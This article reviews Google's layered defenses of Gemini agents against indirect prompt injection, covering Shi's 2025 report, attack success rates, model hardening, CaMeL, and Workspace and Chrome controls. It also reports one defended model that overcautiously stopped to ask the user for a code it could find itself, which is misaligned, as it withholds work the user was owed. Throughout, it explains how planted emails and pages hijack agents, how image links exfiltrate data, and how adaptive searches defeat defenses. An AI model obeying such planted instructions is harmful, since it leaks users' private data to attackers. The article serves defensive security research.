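# Chongyang Shi and Google's layered defense of Gemini agents against indirect prompt injection

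## What is indirect prompt injection, and what part did Chongyang Shi play in Google's response?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools on a user's behalf, for example to send an email. Without talking to the agent, the attacker writes instructions into something it is likely to read for its user, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry, hoping the agent will retrieve and follow them. The problem matters to Google because Gemini, its family of language models, can read people's mail, calendars and documents. Chongyang Shi of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, co-led a 2025 report on making Gemini resist these attacks. Shi also co-authored CaMeL, a design from the same year that places the protection outside the model.

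*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the usual example, in which a user asks an agent to summarize some email. One message comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send the user's private information to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent forwards the data.

The model acts on what it reads by making tool calls. A developer gives it descriptions of the available functions, such as one that reads an email and one that sends a given text to a given recipient. To use a function, the model writes out its name and arguments. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The attacker's email therefore enters the model's input as the result of a legitimate call. Without a further check, the software will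 run a call that the email prompted just as it would run one that the user wanted.

### Why models mix up instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved email as one continuous text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trace the whole vulnerability to this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Developers mark where each part came from, but the markers are also input, and the model has to learn to treat each part accordingly.

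Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of a command before any user input goes into it. The software developer Simon Willison drew the parallel when he named prompt injection in 2022. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same solution isn't available for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data.

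Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, used harmless text to measure how well models make this separation. In one of their 9,160 test cases, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch that also contains a question asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question when it should only have classified the passage. Among the cases where a model answers such a question when it is placed in the instructions, the score is the percentage where the model doesn't answer it when it is placed in the data. Nine models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2%.

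Those raw figures probably make the models look worse than they are, because the test put the data in the slot for user messages, and developers train models to obey users. Better prompting raised GPT-4 from 20.8% to 95.3%, though it did not help one of Google's small Gemma models. Further training brought the seven openly available models to about 95% on average, but the share of questions they answered when they were supposed to fell from 68% to 50%. The models are old now, but anyone who trains a model to ignore embedded instructions still has to check whether it also stops answering questions it should answer.

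Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a more recent explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role, such as user or tool, a model assigns to a piece of text. Text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. If they are right, models only partly preserve the role labels that developers rely on. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters and role labels help but are not a hard security boundary.

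### How the attack differs from a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as helping with a phishing campaign. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and their request may be entirely innocent. Hines and colleagues give the example of an instruction to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. This is an ordinary request if the user typed it, but attempted theft if the agent found it in a document the user asked it to summarize. Training a model to recognize harmful content does little here, because the instruction is illegitimate due to its source.

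Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, define direct prompt injection as an injection that the application's own user types in, for example to misuse a translation service for another purpose. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may put jailbreak phrases into a planted email. Indirect injection differs from the others in how the text reaches the model.

### The threat model

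A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and controls. In the Gemini report, the attacker controls some of the data the agent will retrieve and wants the agent to reveal private information. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or what the private information is, so one trigger has to work in many conversations the attacker cannot see.

Shi and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. Let *u* be the user's request, *s* the private data within the agent's reach and *T* the trigger. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

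$$T^{*}=\arg\max_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,s)}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the agent sends } s \text{ to the attacker}\mid u,s,T\big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the attack works in one conversation. The symbol 𝔼 averages that chance over plausible user requests and secrets, and *T*\* is the trigger with the highest average. Testers cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it by trying a trigger on a sample of conversations and reporting the attack success rate, the share in which the attack achieves its goal.

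Google had already described such a test in January 2025, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. Its testers wrote fictitious conversations in which a user mentions something private, such as a passport or social security number, and then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private detail to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarizes the message. This is harder than provoking just any bad output, because the trigger cannot include the private detail and the attacker has to get the agent to find it. The threat model focuses on leaked data, so a low success rate on this test is little evidence about injections that make an agent delete files or write a false summary.

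### From the first demonstrations to Google's two papers

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models that could search the web, read and send email, and look up contacts. In one demonstration, a malicious email made the assistant read the user's address book and send the same text onward, so the injection spread like a computer worm. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat by hiding instructions in invisible comments on a web page it could read. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in jailbreak text, but the same text worked when it came from the page.

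These demonstrations did not include success rates, but they took little skill, since the prompts often worked on the first attempt. Greshake and colleagues considered possible remedies and found it hard to imagine a foolproof one. For instance, if a capable language model filters instructions out of retrieved text, the text may hijack it, but a simpler model may miss an instruction that the attacker has encoded.

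Much of the work in 2024 tried to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer to the model. The best-known method that relies on prompting alone is spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft. The simplest variant puts special symbols before and after the untrusted document and tells the model to obey nothing between them. A stronger variant, datamarking, replaces every space in the document with an unusual character to mark the source of the text throughout. The strongest variant encodes the whole document in a format such as base64, which only the more capable models at the time could read without mistakes. In the Microsoft team's tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%.

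The result covers only a static attack, meaning one prepared without regard to the defense. All 1,000 test documents carried variations on one simple instruction, to reply with a single keyword, and nobody had adjusted them to get past spotlighting. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily defeat the delimiters. An adaptive attack, which is optimized against the particular defense, is a much harder test.

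At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues changed the model's training instead. They ranked the sources of instructions, with the developer first, then the user, and tool outputs last, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking when instructions conflict. For web browsing, they went further and trained the model to ignore every instruction on a page. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote the injections, and the first model learned to answer as though they were absent. The trained models also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests. Google's later model hardening, which trains a model to recognize and ignore injected instructions, uses much the same idea.

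Benchmarks appeared in the same year. *InjecAgent* (2024) fed models a single piece of malicious data as if a tool had returned it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided working environments for email, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in which the agent has to plan its own tool calls. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that falls for an injection often fails to carry out what the attacker wants. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector lowered that to 8%. The researchers left the benchmark open to new attacks because they thought a fixed set would soon stop being informative.

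Google's January 2025 post took up that concern. It describes automated red teaming, in which software generates attacks on Google's own system and refines them according to how the system responds. Google expected no single defense to solve the problem and wanted to combine such testing with monitoring, heuristic defenses and standard security engineering. (The post credits Greshake "and the NVIDIA team" with the term. The 2023 paper gives Saarland University, the firm sequire technology and the CISPA Helmholtz Center as its authors' affiliations.)

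In a link post under the same title, Willison (2025) objected that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is close to worthless in security, because an adversary keeps looking for attacks that still work and needs only one. Filters play a small part in Google's post, which is about testing an agent, but the objection applies equally to a trained model. It is the main reason for wanting protection that does not depend on the model's judgment.

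In 2025, Shi worked on two papers, one on each of these approaches. The Gemini report mainly covers testing the model with adaptive attacks and training it to resist them. CaMeL treats the model as an untrusted component and uses ordinary software to limit what it can do.

### Shi's role

The Gemini report lists Shi first among its fourteen authors, all at Google DeepMind. According to its statement of contributions, Shi co-led the work and designed the architectures for model interactions, attacks, defenses and integration with post-training, the stage at which developers turn a newly trained model into one that follows instructions and uses tools. The integration with post-training connects the testing to the product, because model hardening depends on feeding successful attacks back into Gemini's training.

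Shi is eighth of the ten listed authors on CaMeL. The lead author is Edoardo Debenedetti, who had earlier led AgentDojo. The author order does not show which part of the design was Shi's, and it would be wrong to call CaMeL Shi's invention.

Google announced the Gemini report, which it calls a white paper, on May 20, 2025. The Security & Privacy Research Team signed the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), so its wording is the team's and not Shi's personally. In it, the team calls Gemini 2.5 Google's "most secure model family to date". This compares Gemini 2.5 only with Google's own earlier models, so it could be true even if Gemini 2.5 still failed fairly often. The team says that no model is completely immune, that determined attackers may find new weaknesses, and that the aim is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex".

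### Defense in depth

Google does not expect the model to resist every attack, so it describes its strategy as defense in depth, a term from ordinary security practice for using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can still stop the attack. The May announcement names three layers: a hardened model, checks on its inputs and outputs, and guardrails for the whole system. In June 2025, Google described its protections for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, its office software, in the same terms in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Another layer is asking the user for confirmation before the agent does something sensitive.

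How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose a hardened model lets through one attack in ten and a separate detector misses one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. But close to one in ten could still get through if the detector is another language model that the same wording deceives. This is why it helps to add a deterministic control, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. A rule against sending mail to unknown addresses may be badly written or get in the user's way, but the wording of an email can't change how the software applies it.

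## How much harder did training make Gemini to hijack?

Gemini 2.5 is the first version of the model that Google trained specifically to resist indirect prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 42% on Gemini 2.5, averaged over the six main tests in the Gemini report. One attack stopped working altogether in one test, while another still succeeded in 95% of cases. These figures describe models from 2025.

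### The test

Shi and colleagues tested one scenario in which the agent has email tools and another in which it has calendar tools. For each, they prepared 2,000 prompts built on synthetic conversations like those in Google's January 2025 post. Software searched for triggers that worked, then tried them on 500 cases not used in the search. The reported attack success rate is that of the best trigger, so a rate of 50% means that one fixed piece of text extracted the private detail in 250 of the 500 conversations.

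With 500 cases, chance can move a result near 50% by about four points either way. The quality of the search probably matters more, because a search can miss the most effective trigger. Each figure is therefore best read as a minimum for what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

### How the software finds triggers

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes the three search methods Google used. They differ in how much information each one uses from a failed attempt.

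Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adapts a method that other researchers built for jailbreaks. An attacking language model writes candidate triggers, often involving role-playing or another invented situation. The software tries them on Gemini, drops the weak ones and has the attacking model refine the promising ones. TAP uses only Gemini's text output, which is roughly what an outsider could observe.

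Actor-Critic also uses a language model to write triggers in ordinary language, but it gets more feedback, because after each attempt the system under attack returns the probability that the attack would have succeeded. These probabilities show which failed triggers came closer to working, and the attacking model uses them to revise its triggers.

Beam Search starts with a blunt request to send the private information to the attacker, then adds random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to the end. It keeps tokens that raise the probability of success and replaces those that don't, so the finished trigger is a plain instruction followed by apparent nonsense.

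Shi and colleagues' fourth method, Linear Generation, produces triggers in bulk as training examples. Refining one trigger over many attempts is useful for measuring the worst case, but training needs many varied triggers.

### Why the test has to adapt to the defense

Before turning to the hardened model, Shi and colleagues tested defenses that can be added to Gemini 2.0 without retraining it. Some change the prompt, for example by adding examples of correct behavior or paraphrasing the retrieved text. Others check the data or the response using a classifier, a filter for improbable strings of words, or the model's own review of its answer.

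A static Actor-Critic attack succeeded 18.0% of the time against Gemini with spotlighting, the Microsoft technique of marking untrusted text. When the attack search ran with spotlighting in place, the success rate rose to 82.4%, because the search found wordings that the defense did not stop.

Across all pairings of a defense with a search method, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of 24 cases and worse in the other eight. Those eight are surprising because an attacker who knows about a defense can always fall back on the static trigger. The likely reason is gradient obfuscation. A search relies on signs of which failed attempts came closest to working. If a defense makes almost all attempts score about the same, the search has little to guide it and can miss triggers that exist. In those eight cases the static result is the better estimate of the risk, because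 the low adaptive result reflects the limits of the search more than the strength of the defense.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for testing defenses with adaptive attacks. It argues that language model evaluations should assume, as cryptographers do, that an adversary knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and got rates above 90% against most of them. Against Spotlighting, the rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The paper shares some authors with the Gemini report, so the two are not fully independent, but it covers many defenses that Google did not build. It also uses a deliberately one-sided standard, in which one successful adaptive attack shows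 that a defense is not robust but a failed one proves little.

One defense in the Gemini report, the user instruction classifier, did keep attack success low, between 0% and 3%. The classifier is a separate check that receives only the user's request and the model's response, and judges whether the response fits the request. Because it never receives the retrieved email, the attacker can influence it only through what Gemini writes.

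The test suited this classifier well. The user had asked for a summary and a successful attack sent an unrequested email, so the mismatch was easy to spot. If the user instead asks the agent to do whatever an email requires, the request alone doesn't determine which actions are legitimate. A false summary would also be hard to catch, because it still looks like what the user asked for.

### How Google hardened the model

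To build the training data, Shi and colleagues first generated scenarios with different conversations and private details. They then ran their automated attacks on these scenarios, collected the triggers that worked, and paired each attacked scenario with a safe response. Google fine-tuned Gemini on these pairs, training it further to produce the safe responses. Google also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

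Google DeepMind described the safe response in the announcement as ignoring the planted instruction and doing what the user originally asked. Training a model to do this is more demanding than training it to refuse. An agent that refused to summarize any inbox containing a suspicious message would leak nothing, but an attacker could disable it with a single email.

Google left the calendar tool out of the training, so the calendar results show how far Gemini's resistance to attacks carries over to a new tool. The email results show how well it resists attacks in a setting the training covered.

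### The results

This table gives the attack success rates for passport numbers.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
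| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |

Shi and colleagues summarize the improvement as a 47% reduction. That number is the average of the last column:

$$\frac{46.2+25.4+70.6+5.4+37.2+98.6}{6}=\frac{283.4}{6}\approx 47.2$$

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. That is a relative drop of about 53%, so the headline figure of 47 slightly understates the change.

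An average is still a poor guide to security, because an attacker can pick whichever method works best. On Gemini 2.5, TAP worked best in both scenarios. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. TAP also needs the least access to the model. Much of the average improvement comes from Beam Search, whose strings of odd tokens may be easier to recognize than a persuasive story.

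SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Unveils Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* presents the email result as making attacks harder and more costly. That is plausible, but a success rate does not measure how much longer it takes to find a good trigger, and an attacker who has found this trigger can use it on any number of people.

Hardening looks much more effective in a static test than against an attack that adapts to the model. On a fixed set of triggers, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but none of those triggers was written for the hardened model. When TAP could search against Gemini 2.5 itself, it found a trigger that worked in more than half of the email cases.

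### Are more capable models more secure?

Comparing Gemini 2.0 with 2.5 is complicated because the newer model differs in much more than its security training. It is more capable, and greater capability can make an agent easier to exploit, as Debenedetti and colleagues had found on AgentDojo.

*Gemini 2.5* contains some evidence of this within one model family. TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, before Google added the hardening. The rate on the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was 64.8%, which Google attributed to the model's lower capability, not greater resistance.

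The same document gives email results for two sizes of Gemini 2.5. The results for Flash, the smaller model, are identical to the Gemini 2.5 email results in the table above. Pro, the larger model, was hijacked more often under two of the three attacks. Actor-Critic succeeded 61.4% of the time against Pro and 40.8% against Flash, while Beam Search succeeded 63.8% of the time against Pro and 4.2% against Flash. The most impressive email result, the near-disappearance of Beam Search attacks, therefore did not extend to Pro. Google concluded that Pro's greater capability still limited what its mitigations could do. TAP, however, succeeded less often against Pro (30.8%) than against Flash (53.6%).

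Other companies' models don't show a simple relationship between capability and robustness either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in a public competition and measured capability by scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's three Claude models, the most capable was also the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues think robustness depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

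*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found no steady trend among OpenAI's models. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. Greater capability does not seem to make a model more secure, so a developer has to test each new model, including different sizes of the same generation.

### Adding a warning to the hardened model

Shi and colleagues also tested whether hardening works better when combined with another defense. They used TAP in the calendar scenario, the attack that hardening had done least to stop. After the retrieved data, they added a warning to the model not to reveal the user's private information.

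On Gemini 2.0, which had no hardening, the warning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 10.8%. Hardening without the warning left it at 94.6%, and using both brought it to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues rightly say that the combination beat either defense alone, but the warning accounted for most of the reduction. In a test of 500 cases with the warning, the hardened model leaked the passport number 31 times and the older model leaked it 54 times.

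If the two defenses had failed independently, about 10.2% of attacks would have succeeded (0.946 × 0.108). The actual rate was somewhat lower, perhaps because the hardened model responds more strongly to the warning. One attack in one scenario is too little evidence to tell.

The short warning outperformed training here, but it names the same harm that the test measures. It offers no obvious protection against an injection that deletes a file or changes an appointment, and it could interfere when the user does want the agent to send someone a passport number. Hardening is at least meant to work more generally, by training Gemini to ignore planted instructions whatever they ask for.

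### Limits of the evidence

The triggers in the test were new, but they came from the same attack methods as the triggers used in training. A model can learn to recognize the style of a particular generator and remain vulnerable to people who write differently. The results from Nasr and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, since three of the 12 defenses they tested rely on training against known attacks, and none of the three proved robust.

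The attacks were also fairly simple in structure, since an injection only had to cause one extra tool call to succeed. An agent that works for hours may read many untrusted documents and make hundreds of calls, and an attacker could spread the harm over several of those calls. The tests were mostly text, so they offer little evidence about instructions hidden in images or audio.

### Did general ability suffer?

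In its announcement, Google DeepMind claims that hardening did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. The evidence in the Gemini report is the model's score of 1392 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

A high Arena score is weak evidence that the hardening did no damage. Gemini 2.5 improved on its predecessor in many ways, and those improvements could have outweighed any harm. Arena votes also reflect which answers people prefer in conversation, while the hardening is more likely to do damage when an agent has to act on an email. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model on Arena and retract the scores they didn't like. It estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data, which can help a developer tune a model to do well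 there.

A better test would compare the same model with and without the defensive training on harmless tasks that involve tools. The Gemini report doesn't include this comparison, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) made one for openly available models in *Meta-SecAlign*. They first tested SecAlign, an earlier training method whose developers had reported a negligible loss of usefulness. With SecAlign, an agent using a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama completed 45.9% of web-navigation tasks, down from 62.2% without it.

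Part of the problem was that SecAlign always put the practice injection at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore the last instruction it received, which in ordinary use often came from the user, so it sometimes returned an empty answer to a legitimate request. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning, the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. With their full method, which also trains the model on answers written by its original version, the largest loss on any of eight benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points.

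In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found a subtler problem. Their defended model had become reluctant to act on any instructions in tool outputs, including steps that the user's request required. One agent had to change a password, which required a verification code that it could look up with its tools. The original model found the code and finished the job. The defended model asked the user for the code, even though its instructions were to complete the task without help.

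On Gemma, Google's family of openly available models, a successor to SecAlign called SecAlign++ lowered performance on harmless AgentDojo tasks by 7 percentage points. Dhouib and colleagues instead trained the model to respond to an attacked conversation as the original model responds to the clean version. This lowered performance by 1 point and reduced attack success from 39.5% to 1.0%, although only against static attacks. Google's claim about Gemini could well be true, since careful hardening can leave performance nearly unchanged. But an agent could get an excellent score on Chatbot Arena and still fail to finish a task such as changing a password.

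## What do controls outside the model and user confirmation add?

Shi and colleagues at Google call model hardening "a necessary but insufficient mitigation" and warn against relying on it alone when deploying a model. They want safeguards around the model that still work when it acts against the user's wishes. Their example is CaMeL, which treats the model itself as untrusted.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

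This account of CaMeL's design comes second-hand from researchers who later extended or tested it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trace the design to two earlier ideas. One is Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, so that the one planning the agent's actions never reads untrusted text. The other is an old security practice of labeling data to control where it can go.

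In CaMeL, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that specifies the tool calls for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the retrieved text and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the quarantined model's answers without showing them to the privileged model.

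Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. If an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to delete files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. But the attacker may get the quarantined model to return a different address for Bob. Separating the models doesn't help here, because the program sends the message to whatever address the quarantined model returns.

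The labels deal with this second attack. Each value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call based on its contents and labels. A policy could forbid messages to any address taken from an untrusted channel. That would stop the attacker, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address, because both addresses have the same label.

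Someone also has to write and maintain these policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also point out that CaMeL doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so a summary could repeat an attacker's instruction and the user could act on it.

### What the separation costs

An agent that has to plan before reading any data can't do some tasks. If a user asks it to do whatever an email requires, the necessary steps are in the email, which the planner can't read. For other tasks, the planner has to write a program that handles data it hasn't seen.

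In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much CaMeL reduces task completion, using 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to lose less. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies. Adding them would probably have blocked more legitimate actions.

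In a separate test based on AgentDojo, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 24.6% of the time without CaMeL and 0.4% with it. The attacks were static, which matters less here than for a trained model, because rewording an email gains an attacker little if the planner never reads it. The few attacks that succeeded exploited handoffs between agents. One agent copied untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass untrusted text separately, no attacks succeeded, but performance on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

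Agents that operate a computer by clicking are a harder case, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. It is difficult to write policies for clicks because a click at certain coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, while a call to send an email has a clear meaning. The planner also has to prepare for screens it can't see. Plans for these agents had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan.

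(Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote both CaMeL and the Gemini report, is also an author of these two studies, so they are not fully independent of the original team.)

### Why Google combines rules with models' judgment

In May 2025, Google published a broader strategy for agents, *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025). It proposes that every agent should have identifiable people in control of it, limited powers, and actions and plans that those people can observe. Christoph Kern also co-authored CaMeL.

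They use "limited powers" to mean permissions that change with the task. For example, an agent helping with creative writing should not be able to delete files. They describe enforcing these limits with a policy engine, which is software that intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. One example rule blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user's approval for purchases between $100 and $500. Another stops the agent from sending email outside the organization just after it has read data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

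These controls are deterministic, so developers can test them and predict what they will do. But they don't account for context. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document could be what the user asked for or could be theft, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two. Writing good rules for every action an agent might take is also difficult.

A model can judge context better than fixed rules can. Developers can train the agent's own model to resist attacks, add smaller models that look for injections, or have a model review the agent's plan. But a new attack can fool any of these, and nobody can predict exactly how they will fail. The strategy therefore uses models for unclear cases and fixed rules to limit the worst outcome. In the purchase example, no injection can make the agent spend $600 at once, though a hijacked agent could still spend $99 without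 asking.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) takes a stricter position than Google. It recommends that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it proposes building agents that do less. Google accepts some remaining risk to keep its agents general.

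In the abstract of their May 2025 paper, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the strategy an "aspirational framework". The paper is therefore evidence of what Google was aiming for, while descriptions of individual products are a better guide to what it built.

### What reached Gemini and Workspace

In June 2025, Google described five protections it was adding around the hardened model in the Gemini app and Workspace. Content classifiers, which Google was then still rolling out, are separate machine-learning models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out before Gemini answers. Google also places reminders around the retrieved content, instructing Gemini to keep to the user's task and ignore other instructions.

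A third protection covers links and images. An attacker can try to make Gemini write an image link with the user's private data in its web address. When the image loads, the request sends that data to the attacker's server, even if the user clicks on nothing. Gemini therefore doesn't display images from external addresses, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing flags as suspicious.

Gemini also asks for confirmation before certain risky operations, such as deleting calendar events. When a defense stops an attack, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to more information.

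By April 2026, Workspace had a central policy engine that governed user confirmation, link sanitizing and rules about which tools an agent may use in sequence (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears. Gavish calls all three defenses deterministic, but confirmation is only partly so, because software can guarantee that the question appears but the answer depends on the user.

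Workspace Studio, a tool for automating office tasks, limits permissions further by giving each automation its own identity with only some of its owner's permissions, according to Quinney (2026) in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*. An automation that sends email through Gmail, for example, has no access to the owner's files in Google Drive, so an injection could still expose the owner's mail, but not those files.

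### What reached Chrome

Chrome's agent can open websites, click and type for the user. Google released it as auto browse on January 28, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Parker (2025) had described its defenses the month before in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

One control outside the model is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini-based model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model has to propose a different one, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. The critic resembles the user instruction classifier that Shi and colleagues tested, which also checked the agent's response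 without reading the untrusted data.

Parker says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. But CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted text, while Chrome's planner reads web pages and the critic reviews the actions it proposes. An attacker who hijacks Chrome's planner may therefore still find an action that looks reasonable to the critic. The critic is also a language model, so its verdicts are not deterministic. Results from Foerster and colleagues suggest why Google might have preferred this arrangement, since an agent that can't look at the page before planning loses much of its usefulness.

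Agent Origin Sets limit which origins (roughly, websites) the agent can use. In the full design, Chrome keeps one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of those where it may also click and type. If the user is logged in to a bank in another tab, a hijacked agent shopping for T-shirts should have no access to the bank's site. The first version tracked only the second list.

This control is partly deterministic. The browser can withhold content from a site that isn't on the list, but a variant of the critic decides whether to add a newly visited site. If it added a site by mistake, the browser would give the agent access to that site.

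Chrome also requires confirmation more strictly for some actions than for others. The agent must ask permission before opening banking or medical sites on a fixed list. It also needs permission to sign in through Google Password Manager, which does not expose the password to the agent. Parker promises less for payments, messages and other consequential actions, writing only that the agent "will try to pause".

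### How Google's lists compare

Google doesn't use one standard list of layers. For example, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) condenses Chrome's defenses into three pillars. The table sorts each document's main defenses by what carries them out.

| Document | Ordinary software | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues, May 2025, agents in general | Policy engine, limited permissions | Adversarial training, guard models, review of plans | Confirmation of critical actions |
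| Google, June 2025, Gemini and Workspace | Image and link sanitizing | Hardened model, content classifiers, security reminders | Confirmation, security notices |
| Parker, December 2025, Chrome | Enforcement of origin limits, list of sensitive sites, check on web addresses | Hardened model, spotlighting, critic, page classifier | Confirmation, work log |
| Gavish, April 2026, Workspace | Link sanitizing, rules on combining tools | Hardened model, other model-based defenses | Confirmation |
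| Berschadski, August 2026, Chrome | Enforcement of origin limits | Critic | Approval, work log |
| Quinney, August 2026, Workspace Studio | Restricted identity, data-access rules | Classifiers, self-reflection check | Owner's approval |

All six combine the three types of defense, but a longer list doesn't mean better protection. None of the product posts gives an attack success rate for a single layer or for the whole system. Gavish describes running simulated attacks with a defense on and then off, which is the right comparison, but doesn't publish the results.

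### The malicious email, layer by layer

In the earlier example, a user asks Gemini to summarize an inbox that contains a planted email with instructions to send the user's passport number to an attacker. A content classifier may remove the email. If it doesn't, the reminders and the model's hardening may lead Gemini to ignore the instructions. All of these defenses depend on a model's judgment.

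If they all fail, Gemini produces a call to send the number. A policy engine with a rule against sending external email after reading untrusted content would block the call or ask the user to confirm it. If Gemini puts the number in the address of an external image instead, the sanitizer stops the image from loading.

In Chrome, the critic should detect that sending a message is unrelated to summarizing an inbox. In CaMeL, the program for writing a summary would have no step that sends anything, and the email couldn't add one.

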